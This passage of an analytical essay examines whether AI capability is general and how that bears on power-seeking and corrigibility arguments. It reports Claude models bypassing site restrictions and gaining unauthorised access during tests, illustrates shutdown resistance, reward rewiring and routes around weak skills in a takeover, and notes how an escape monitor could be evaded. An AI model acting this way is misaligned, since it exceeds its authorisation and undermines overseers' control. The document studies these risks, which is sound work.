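|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Chemistry, biology and research mathematics | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks, such as software projects | About level with skilled generalists |
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Legacy question answering | Older, easier question sets | No useful comparison, since nobody ran these tests on current models |

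Models' lead over experts in science partly reflects how much they can remember. On one set of chemistry questions, experts scored 43% and the best model 81%, but a chemist doesn't need to know the whole field to do good research. In mathematics, at least, AI has gone well beyond recall by settling famous open problems.

The human comparisons are less certain than the table suggests. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis found different sets of axes. The analysts therefore assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill, and that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last. Six of ten runs then agreed on where people stand. The other four found the same axes but put most human groups much lower on agentic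 capabilities and leading models below average people on fluid intelligence. Collecting more human test scores would do more to resolve this disagreement than further statistical analysis.

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing people and AI systems on the same ten cognitive faculties and reporting how each system compares with the human sample. It also warns that a model can give very different results when it repeats a complex task, so some apparent unevenness in its abilities may be noise.

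But many models share some of this unevenness. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) compared systems on eight abilities and found that their profiles differed in level but had broadly the same shape. Language, social cognition and memory for facts were among the strongest abilities. Planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence (the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight) were among the weakest. The table of three imaginary models shows the same pattern. A system that outperforms another in language probably outperforms it in planning too, but both are worse at planning than at language.

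### Do better models do better at everything?

Researchers usually answer this with principal component analysis. They start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test, then find the weighted sum of the columns that captures as much of the difference between models as possible. This sum is the first principal component. If all the tests rank models in much the same way, it captures nearly all of the difference, and one number per model is enough. If the tests have nothing in common, it captures little more than a single test would.

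When every pair of $K$ tests has the same correlation $r$, the first component's share of the variance is

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

Twelve tests with a correlation of 0.73 between each pair give a share of 75%. Twelve uncorrelated tests give 8%, but two uncorrelated tests give 50%. So a high share is less impressive when it comes from only a few tests.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human ability tests. The study used factor analysis, a method related to principal component analysis that tries to separate what the tests share from what is specific to each. The general factor accounted for 66% of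 the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people.

Part of this difference comes from the tests. Ilić and Gignac included no tests of spatial ability, and similar tests correlate more strongly than varied ones. Benchmarks can also have thousands of questions, so their scores are more reliable than those of a person who gets tired. The average correlation falls to 0.63 among the six shortest tests. That is still higher than the 0.55 to 0.60 among the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test, so the tests probably don't explain the whole difference.

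Later studies found a dominant dimension in other sets of models. Haznitrama and colleagues examined standard benchmarks alongside their psychological tests. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a leaderboard from July 2026, including four benchmarks that imitate paid work or the use of software tools. David Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* covered well-known models from 2019 to 2025.

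| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the leading dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable because the studies used different tests and statistics. Zhu's 96 entries also include some models more than once, at different reasoning settings.

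Epoch AI compared benchmarks in pairs and found a median correlation of 0.79 between those in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between those in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test nearly as well as its rank on another coding test does.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the first component captured about half the variance. This is lower than the other figures, but it comes from a larger and more varied set of benchmarks. Models scored high on the second component, which was only borderline significant, if they were good at computer-based tasks and bad at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the component is called "Claudiness". Ho and colleagues had noticed a similar pattern in the errors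 of their one-number scale, which underestimated a Claude model on a coding benchmark and overestimated several Claude models on a benchmark that used images.

### How much is just progress over time?

Developers improved many abilities between 2019 and 2026, so a 2026 model beats a 2019 model at nearly everything. This creates correlations between benchmark scores even when the abilities tested have no direct connection. Similarly, children with bigger feet tend to have larger vocabularies because both increase with age.

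Krakauer estimated how each score rises with release date, then analysed how much better or worse each model did than others of its time. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations stayed positive. In Zhu's data, the same adjustment lowered the first factor's share of the variance that the tests have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the data are compatible with anything from no fall to one of more than 30 points. Zhu points out that the adjustment removes real progress along with any accident of timing. Still, a single factor remained dominant in both studies, so release dates don't fully explain why the scores correlate.

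Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened as developers have specialised. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, then 80%, then 64% from September 2024 onwards. The last period contains only four models. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models from the previous period to remove any real connection between the tests, the first component still reached 64% about one time in twenty. Chance would produce such a figure more often with four models, so we can't tell from it whether the general factor weakened. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few for this test.

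His comparison of the two middle periods is better because each lasted about a year or less, so release dates should matter little. With a fifth benchmark included, the share fell from 92% to 77% between them. But each period had only seven models, so one unusual model can change the result. Zhu's larger and more recent data show no sign that the leading dimension has disappeared.

The measurements do show that a single general factor leaves something out. Zhu hid each of the four work-related benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the others explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. The gain from using three factors was small and went away with a different type of statistical model, but it appeared for most of the academic benchmarks too. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyzed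 more than 4,000 models and also got the best predictions by combining a general factor with a separate factor for each benchmark. It found that progress on one benchmark can come with losses on another. Many of the models were modified copies of a few originals, so they provide less independent evidence than 4,000 separately developed models would.

These studies can find only the dimensions that their tests measure. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that current benchmarks largely miss several human abilities, including lifelong learning, cognitive flexibility and awareness of one's own thinking. If models vary in these abilities independently of their exam results, the general factor would be weaker in a fuller set of tests. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested creativity separately and found that a single factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance across six creative domains in 83 models. The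 factor persisted after controlling for abstract reasoning. A broad creative ability that isn't just reasoning would mean there are two broad dimensions rather than one. Safety behaviour may have even more dimensions, since *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found three factors behind eight safety benchmarks.

### Correlation without a general ability

The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a general intelligence, $g$, to explain it. Godfrey Thomson replied in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916) that the same correlations could arise without a general intelligence. His argument also applies to machines.

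Suppose there are ten abilities, all independent of each other, so that knowing how good a model is at one reveals nothing about the other nine. Each test draws on six of them, chosen at random, and the score is the sum of those six. If the abilities all vary by the same amount, two tests that share $s$ abilities have a correlation of $s/6$. Two random sets of six out of ten share 3.6 abilities on average:

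$$\text{average shared} = \frac{6 \times 6}{10} = 3.6, \qquad \text{average correlation} = \frac{3.6}{6} = 0.6$$

Any two tests that each draw on six of the ten abilities must share at least two, so no correlation can be below one third. All the tests therefore correlate positively, even though the example includes no general ability. With twelve such tests, the first principal component would account for about 63% of the variance or slightly more, close to the 66% that Ilić and Gignac attribute to their general factor. If each test drew on a little over seven of the ten abilities, the tests would match the average correlation of 0.73 in Ilić and Gignac's data.

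The first component in this example is roughly the sum of all ten abilities. It is a useful summary, since a model with a high total will usually do well on a new test of the same kind, but it doesn't cause anything. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* explains that psychologists call a factor "reflective" if it causes the test scores and "formative" if it results from them. The scores look the same either way. *A Sampling Theory of Ability*, an early chapter on the theory, reports that Spearman's own criterion wrongly indicated a general factor in scores made by random overlap.

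Thomson's theory may not hold for people. *A note on Thomson's sampling theory for correlations among mental tests* (Willerman and Bailey, 1987) argued that at least some correlated abilities are anatomically or functionally independent in the brain, which would leave no overlap to explain the correlation. Others have revived the theory. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes it as hard to dismiss because nobody seems able to design a test that measures exactly one thing.

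That last point applies strongly to AI benchmarks. A physics question, a legal question and a coding task all require a model to read English, follow instructions and keep track of several steps. A model that is bad at following instructions will lose marks on all three, even if its knowledge of the three subjects is unrelated. Thomson's argument means that a large first component would appear whether or not models had a general ability, but it doesn't prove that they lack one.

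### "Deep" and "contingent" explanations

The correlations could also come from differences in how much money developers have. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability, which improves everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and developers have to work on each one separately because customers want models with many abilities. A company with more money and talent therefore ends up ahead on most of them.

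The history of AI offers examples of both. DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Early language models learned to predict the next word of ordinary web text, then beat specialised systems at many language tasks that nobody had trained them to do. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It sees stronger evidence in developers' spending on training data for particular industries. If one ability governed everything, most of that spending would be unnecessary. But developers might also buy this data because specialised training improves other abilities.

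Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that they can't have practised, and checking whether the results correlate with general capability. Outsiders struggle to tell what counts as unusual, because they don't know what was in the training data. Well-known tests are also a biased sample, because a benchmark attracts attention when leading models do badly on it.

Haznitrama and colleagues' psychological tests are close to what Epoch AI has in mind. Across ten models, the combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of standard benchmarks, as we would expect in a deep world. But one component, a set of visual pattern puzzles, correlated at only 0.09. With ten models, the true value could be anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.7, so we can't conclude much from this result. The same experiment with a hundred models would be informative.

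A more direct test would be to train a model further on a single skill and then test it on many tasks that have no obvious connection to that skill. In a fully deep world, any real gain would appear on all of those tasks, while in a fully contingent world, only the trained skill would improve. In Thomson's example, raising one of the ten abilities by a standard deviation would raise scores on about 60% of the tests by 0.4 of a standard deviation each and leave the rest unchanged. Leaderboards can't replace this experiment, because the models they compare differ in size, data, design and budget all at once.

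Measurements already suggest that a single ability doesn't explain everything, because several factors predict hidden scores better than one. Abilities don't look completely separate either, since training on web text helped with so many tasks. The measurements support two of the four assumptions an alignment agenda can make, namely that one system can have a broad range of abilities and that abilities rise together. They give little support to the assumption that one ability underlies the rest. People usually cite the large first component as evidence for that assumption, but the component would appear even without a single underlying ability.

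The difference matters most for abilities that developers don't want their models to have. Suppose a company wants a model that is excellent at programming but bad at hacking, so it leaves hacking out of the training data. This fails in a deep world, because the model becomes good at hacking as it becomes good at everything else, but it works in a contingent world, at least until somebody trains the missing skill. Thomson's version is in between: the model learns the many parts of hacking that are also parts of programming.

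## Does the argument that AI would seek power need general intelligence?

A model that can hack is dangerous in the hands of a criminal. Many alignment researchers have a further worry, which is that an AI system might use such skills to gain power against the wishes of the people who built it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the standard argument for this, building on work by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. It has three premises:

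- Orthogonality: intelligence and final goals are independent, so a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, even one as trivial as making paperclips. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake.
- Instrumental convergence: whatever its final goal is, an intelligent system can usually achieve more of it by gaining resources and avoiding shutdown.
- Capability: a sufficiently intelligent system would succeed at this even if people tried to stop it.

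The conclusion is that a system with the wrong goal could take control from humanity without being hostile to people. All three premises refer to intelligence, so the argument seems easy to reject for anyone who denies that general intelligence exists.

Orthogonality is the easiest premise to keep without general intelligence. "Any level of intelligence" means little if intelligence has no single level, but we can restate the premise for each skill. Being good at planning, hacking or persuasion doesn't determine what a system uses the skill for. The premise claims only that a capable system could have a bad goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for defending this possibility and then arguing as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely.

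### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. When its defenders say that a superintelligent system would be out of human control, they mean general intelligence, a greater degree of the human kind. This includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it matters, as when an adult playing chess with a young child decides to lose because the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it. When they say that intelligence is compatible with any goal, they mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a goal that someone else has set. Müller and Cannon think each claim is true in its own sense, but the conclusion doesn't follow because the claims are about different kinds of intelligence.

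Müller and Cannon imagine a successor to AlphaGo that wants only to win at Go. Defenders of the argument suppose that it could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary, because a system that can think beyond the board should also be able to think about its goal, and one that can't is no threat to humanity.

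Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the system could think about its goal, but would need some standard to judge it by. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. Its goal is still to maximise paperclips, so it judges each choice by how many paperclips would result, and usually keeps the goal it has. Häggström adds that being able to consider an idea is different from accepting it. For example, a more intelligent agent is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. Similarly, if "better" just means "leads to more wins at Go", then keeping a promise is no better than breaking it when the number of wins is the same, and a very intelligent Go player would not believe otherwise.

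Häggström allows for exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser adopts a new goal, and promise to maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips if it does. The maximiser would then change its goal, because that would produce the most paperclips.

Häggström's reply works for an agent with one settled goal that it uses to judge everything. People don't have such a goal, and Häggström attributes our flexibility to confusion about what we want. A language model trained on human writing might be just as unsettled. So he shows that an intelligent system could keep a bad goal after thinking about it, which is all the orthogonality thesis requires, but he doesn't show that real systems will.

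He also leaves open the possibility of moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone's goals are. If moral realism is true, and understanding what is right is enough to make any agent do it, orthogonality fails for agents intelligent enough to understand what is right. Müller and Cannon note that Kant thought moral insight motivates people to act and that Hume denied this. Everyday experience seems to support Hume, since plenty of people do things they know are wrong.

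Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage, perhaps a catastrophe. They deny only that the standard argument establishes a risk to humanity's existence. Their objection depends on the idea that a system able to think about its off switch must be able to revise its goals. These look like separate abilities, because one concerns what a system knows about the world and the other concerns what it is trying to achieve.

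### Three properties in place of AGI

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, rebuilds the argument without relying on general intelligence. He considers AI systems with three properties:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
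- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: its model of the world is good enough to predict what would happen if it gained or lost power over people. For example, it could predict the consequences of resisting shutdown about as accurately as a person could.

He then argues that people will probably be able to build such systems by 2070 and will have strong incentives to do so. He also argues that it will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than systems that do but still look attractive to use. In his argument, some of the systems with this flaw will seek power once in use, and this could grow until humanity is permanently disempowered, which would be an existential catastrophe. In April 2021 he put the probability of all this at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%.

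Carlsmith states that advanced capability doesn't require AGI or superintelligence. He sometimes uses the word "intelligence" for a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning and communicating, and says readers who dislike the word can substitute the list. He also avoids assuming that AI systems maximise a utility function, an assumption that some versions of the argument try to derive from coherence theorems (mathematical results about consistent choice).

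Advanced capability and agentic planning are particular skills. Strategic awareness is closer to generality because it requires broad knowledge, but a system can know about many things without being good at doing them. Language models acquire this knowledge easily. Carlsmith pointed out that training a system on huge amounts of internet text makes it hard to keep the system ignorant of its situation. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) pairs his strategic awareness condition with a narrower one, that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test for this narrower condition without deciding whether the system is generally intelligent.

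Someone who favours specialised AI could reply that useful systems don't need all three properties. Translating a document or classifying a protein doesn't seem to require long-term planning or strategic awareness. Carlsmith agrees, and says he would find it very reassuring if most valuable work were like this. He expects otherwise, because people want systems that act in the world as well as systems that give advice. The market for AI agents suggests he was right.

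A bigger weakness is that his definition covers systems that might not be very threatening. He made it broad on purpose, and doubts that any threshold of capability is both necessary and sufficient for danger. If he had to be more precise, he would choose the point at which machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is close to some definitions of AGI, although he doesn't think the threat depends on reaching it. So he can describe a system that might seek power without referring to AGI, but we may need the concept to judge whether the system would succeed.

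### A robot with an off switch

A system can have a reason to resist shutdown with far less than Carlsmith's three properties. One example is a hypothetical warehouse robot that can only move objects. Its software chooses the plan that leads to the most deliveries on average. The robot can deliver 100 parcels in a shift, but there is a 30% chance that somebody will switch it off after 50. It can prevent this by pushing a crate in front of the switch, which takes the same time as 5 deliveries.

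$$\text{leave the switch alone: } 0.7 \times 100 + 0.3 \times 50 = 85$$

$$\text{block the switch: } 100 - 5 = 95$$

So the robot blocks the switch. In general, blocking is the better plan whenever

$$p \times L > c$$

where $p$ is the probability of shutdown, $L$ is the number of deliveries that a shutdown would cost, and $c$ is the cost of preventing it. Here $p \times L$ is 15 and $c$ is 5. The robot can't speak, write software or do anything else that people associate with general intelligence, and nobody gave it the goal of staying on. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point about a robot that "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead", a line that Müller and Cannon quote.

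The software considers the crate plan only because its model of the world includes the switch as well as the shelves and parcels. AlphaGo's model of the world covers only the Go board, so it doesn't resist shutdown, even though Carlsmith counts it as a planner. The robot needs to know about nothing outside its job except the switch, so it can have a reason to resist shutdown without being able to reflect on its goals, an ability that Müller and Cannon's objection would require.

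The robot also loses its reason to block the switch if the designers change its objective. Suppose they credit it with the 50 deliveries it misses whenever somebody switches it off. Leaving the switch alone then scores 100, while blocking it still scores 95. Making this change is easy in a warehouse with one switch and one way to block it, but much harder for a system that can affect its overseers in ways its designers didn't think of.

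Carlsmith describes a real experiment with a similar result. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek, rewarding hiders for staying out of sight and seekers for finding them. The hiders learned to take control of blocks and ramps and lock them in place, although they got no reward for touching them. This is limited evidence, as he acknowledges, because it isn't clear how much planning the agents did. The researchers also didn't try to discourage the agents from taking control of objects, which the developer of a commercial product would do.

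For this reason Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could be false. He imagines an AI system that runs a power grid and wrongly sends all the electricity to one of two towns. Taking over more computers might help it do this, but perhaps it never considers such plans, because its developers penalised every attempt to gain power that they saw in training. He thinks this is possible but delicate, because the system would have to keep overlooking plans that work despite knowing enough to find them.

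Critics also point out that many intelligent people have no interest in power. Carlsmith replies that most people wouldn't devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. How much power an agent seeks depends partly on how easily it can get that power. In the robot example, being better at moving crates would lower $c$. Similarly, an AI system that is excellent at hacking can easily get into another computer. An uneven system might therefore seek power mainly in the ways that its strengths make easy.

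### When one skill is missing

Uneven abilities could matter most for the capability premise. Suppose that taking power requires planning, hacking, persuasion and control of physical equipment. One system has a 99% chance of succeeding at each of the first three and a 20% chance with physical equipment. Another has a 70% chance at each of the four. If the chances are independent, multiplying them gives the first system about a 19% chance of succeeding at everything and the second about 24%.

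| What success requires | Uneven system | Even system |
|---|---|---|
| All four skills | 19% | 24% |
| All four, but the system can hire help with physical equipment that works 90% of the time | 87% | 31% |
| Any one skill, using the system's best | 99% | 70% |

In the first row, the uneven system does worse even though its average skill is higher, 0.79 against 0.70. An even system with the same 0.79 average would succeed about 39% of the time, twice as often as the uneven one. This holds generally because the product of several numbers with a given average is largest when they are all equal.

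It also supports a suggestion by Morris and colleagues, the Google DeepMind researchers who proposed the jaggedness index. They argue that a highly jagged system may be a specialist that can't carry out complex plans across several domains without human help. Its limited abilities, and the extra human oversight they would probably bring, "arguably" make it less likely to escape control than a smoother system. Morris and colleagues also note that complex catastrophic actions rarely depend on a single narrow skill, which suggests that the first row of the table is more realistic than the last.

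The second row reverses the result. If the system can get help with its weak skill, its chance of success depends only on its other skills. The help could come from a tool, another AI system, or a person paid online who never learns what the job is for. Repeated attempts can work almost as well as getting help. A system with a 20% chance at the weak step has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, provided that nobody notices the failures. An uneven system's safety is also fragile, because improving its weak skill from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles its overall chance to 39%. Improving one of the even system's skills by the same amount only raises its chance from 24% to 31%.

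How easily a system can get around a weakness depends on which skill is weak. A system that is bad at handling equipment can hire a technician, but poor planning may keep a system from realizing that it needs one. Moving the 0.2 from equipment to planning would make the weakness much harder to get around, but it would not change the jaggedness index if the human baselines were the same.

Morris and colleagues also describe how unevenness could increase risk, which they call the "Golem Problem". A system with superhuman coding ability but little sense of context might pursue a narrow objective without anticipating the consequences. They call for empirical research on how unevenness relates to real risks. Until that research exists, the safest reading of their suggestion is that a missing skill protects people only while the system has no other way to complete its task.

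### What Claude did on real websites

Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that narrow systems could help people make biological weapons or launch large cyberattacks. But it lists loss of control among the risks that "do rely on the existence of AGI", and gives no argument for this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues instead that systems that don't surpass people in every domain can still be hard to control if people use them widely enough or connect them to important decisions.

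Some evidence now comes from real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude did things it should not have done on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Claude exploited a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form and got around access restrictions. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for internal evaluations.

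Anthropic considers this behaviour much less severe than some earlier incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error made that description false. The cases are hard to interpret because a model that believed its instructions would have had no reason to think it was affecting anyone.

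In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The test ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so the results are little guide to how often customers would see such behaviour. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious as the four earlier cases, but this doesn't help much in estimating that rate either, because many of the transcripts came from work unrelated to hacking.

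These incidents are evidence that an uneven system with a limited task will sometimes take unauthorised steps. Several of the steps in the October report were ways around a restriction, which instrumental convergence would predict on a small scale. But none of the kinds of behaviour it lists is an attempt to avoid shutdown or build up lasting power. The incidents also aren't evidence that Claude could succeed against people trying to stop it, since Anthropic was able to cut off its web access. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe doesn't automatically support the rest.

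Whether Transformer is right therefore depends on what "loss of control" means. If it means an AI system taking consequential actions that nobody authorised, this has already happened with systems that many researchers don't regard as AGI. If it means humanity permanently losing power to AI, a system would need many more skills, or ways to obtain them. That might require something close to AGI, but Transformer would have to show that no uneven system could make up for its weaknesses.

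The incidents don't refute Morris and colleagues, who claimed only that jagged systems may pose less risk. To test that claim, researchers would need to give the same tasks and access to an uneven model and a smoother one with similar average ability, then compare how often each exceeds its instructions. It would also help to know why Claude exceeded its own. If it had the technical skill to get past a restriction but not the judgement to see why the restriction was there, its unevenness contributed to the incidents.

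Developers can guard against power-seeking without settling whether it requires general intelligence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. The classifier recognises particular actions, so it doesn't depend on whether the model is generally intelligent. To get past it, a model would need the specific skill of making an escape attempt look like ordinary work.

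## Does the theory of ideal rational agents still apply?

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would choose and plan. Researchers hope the results will apply to any powerful AI system, however engineers build it. The programme developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky. MIRI made agent foundations its focus from 2013.

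Much of the theory of ideal rational agents is about consistent choice, which doesn't require general intelligence, since an agent can be consistent or inconsistent about only a few options. The theory may seem to depend on general intelligence because an ideal agent such as AIXI is about as general as an agent can be.

### Paying to end up where you started

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens in 1955 with a professor and a corrupt dean who has three contracts on the desk.

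| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

The professor prefers contract A to B and B to C, because in each case the first is more prestigious and pays only slightly less. But he prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. He already has A. He gives the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. He is back with contract A and has $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

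A professor who knew about all three offers in advance could avoid the loss by refusing one of them. Gustafsson therefore gives a version that works even on people who plan ahead. The dean first offers to let the professor keep A for $20, with no further offers. If he refuses, he can have B for nothing, and if he refuses that too, he can choose between C and A. The professor works backwards. At the last step he would choose C, so refusing B means getting C. He prefers B to C, so he would accept B. Refusing to pay the $20 therefore leads to B. If he prefers A to B by more than $20, he pays for a contract he could have kept for free.

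An agent that maximises expected utility can't have preferences like these. Its preferences come from a function $u$, which gives every outcome $o$ a number, and it ranks each option $X$ by

$$EU(X) = \sum_{o} p_X(o)\,u(o)$$

where $p_X(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ under that option. The professor's preferences would need $u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A)$, which is impossible.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved exactly which preferences fit such a function. They have to satisfy four axioms:

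- Completeness: between any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting Z instead.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

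*There are no coherence theorems* points out that the theorem doesn't prove that every agent that fails to maximise expected utility is open to exploitation, though it is often taken to. The theorem contains no claim about exploitation, and it doesn't imply that any real agent will satisfy the axioms. Money-pump arguments are meant to supply the link to exploitation, but they need assumptions of their own.

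Completeness is the axiom most open to challenge. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none if the egg comes with a dollar. They are not indifferent, because the extra dollar would then make them prefer the egg. Such a person could swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and lose a dollar without ever acting against a preference. But they can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Gustafsson's argument for completeness rules out this policy by assuming that a rational choice depends only on the options still available. Even if that assumption is right, a developer could train an AI system to follow the policy, and the system would be safe from this kind of money pump without maximising expected utility. Gustafsson's arguments for the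 other three axioms also assume completeness.

None of this requires general ability. Suppose a warehouse robot prefers charging bay A to B, B to C and C to A, and each move uses 2% of its battery. Three moves bring it back to the first bay with 6% less charge, even if it knows only about charging bays. The mathematics is the same whether an agent is choosing among three bays or among every option in the world.

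The prediction that advanced AI will become consistent in all its choices requires something like the assumption that abilities rise together and that consistency is one of them. Training removes an inconsistency only if the inconsistency hurts performance during training. An AI system that trades shares might lose any cyclic preferences about shares, because rivals would profit from them, but stay inconsistent about everything else.

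Even knowing that an agent is completely consistent would tell us little about what it does. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that an agent that never does anything counts as a utility maximiser, since its utility function could give the highest value to doing nothing. It adds that maximising expected utility can take more computation than it is worth. So these theorems still hold if general intelligence is not a coherent category, but they were never enough to show that AI would be dangerous.

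### Agents that accept correction

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong set out the problem formally in 2015. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains, they wanted an agent that obeys shutdown commands, doesn't deceive its operators, preserves safety measures and tends to repair them if they break. The philosopher Elliott Thornley works on a narrower problem, in which the agent has to shut down when someone presses a button, without trying to prevent or cause the press. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* drops the rule against causing the press, because perhaps an agent should encourage people to shut it down if its actions are about to lead to catastrophe.

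One proposed solution is utility indifference, which gives an agent the reward it would have expected if nobody had switched it off. The warehouse robot that got credit for its missed deliveries was a simple example. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a flaw in a naive version of this idea. Suppose the robot can take a corridor past its supervisor, where it expects to make 90 deliveries, or a back corridor, where it expects to make 100 and nobody can reach the switch. If it gets credit for 90 deliveries when the supervisor switches it off, it has no reason to resist in the first corridor, but it still takes the back one. Raising the credit above 90 would give a robot in the first corridor a reason to get itself switched off.

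*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a more general limit for agents that maximise a single stream of rewards and whose options include rewiring their own reward and shutting down. Suppose that ordinary rewards run from 0 to 1 per step, that each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, and that rewiring gives the agent 2.5 on every later step.

| Action | Total value to the agent |
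|---|---|
| Shut down | 0 |
| Work as intended | At most $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ |
| Rewire its reward | At least $0.9 \times 2.5/(1-0.9) = 22.5$ |

The agent rewires its reward. The paper proves that no single reward function can meet all five of the 2015 criteria across the whole class of such problems. The result does not rule out agents that avoid combining everything into one reward.

This proof covers finite decision problems, which can be very small, so it needs no assumption about generality. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) presents an older construction that does refer to AGI. The construction meets six criteria under certain conditions, but one step relies on the claim that "all likely AGI agents" will have an incentive not to build unstoppable helpers for parts of their task. Without the reference to AGI, this step seems to need an agent that can foresee the trouble an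 unstoppable helper would cause. A system with uneven abilities might lack that particular skill, so less general ability could make an agent harder to correct.

Thornley's own proposal relies on gaps in an agent's preferences, which completeness forbids. If an agent has no preference between running for a short time and running for a long time, it has no reason to give anything up to prevent or hasten its shutdown. He and his colleagues have tried this with simple agents that move around a small grid. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish found that unfinished tasks lead some current language models to resist shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites their study and offers a way to turn any record of an agent's work into a shutdown test.

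### The sharp left turn

Generality matters much more to MIRI's argument that these problems are urgent. Soares predicts that at some point an AI system's abilities will start to generalise far beyond its training, while its alignment will not. He calls this a "sharp left turn". The system would master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less by itself.

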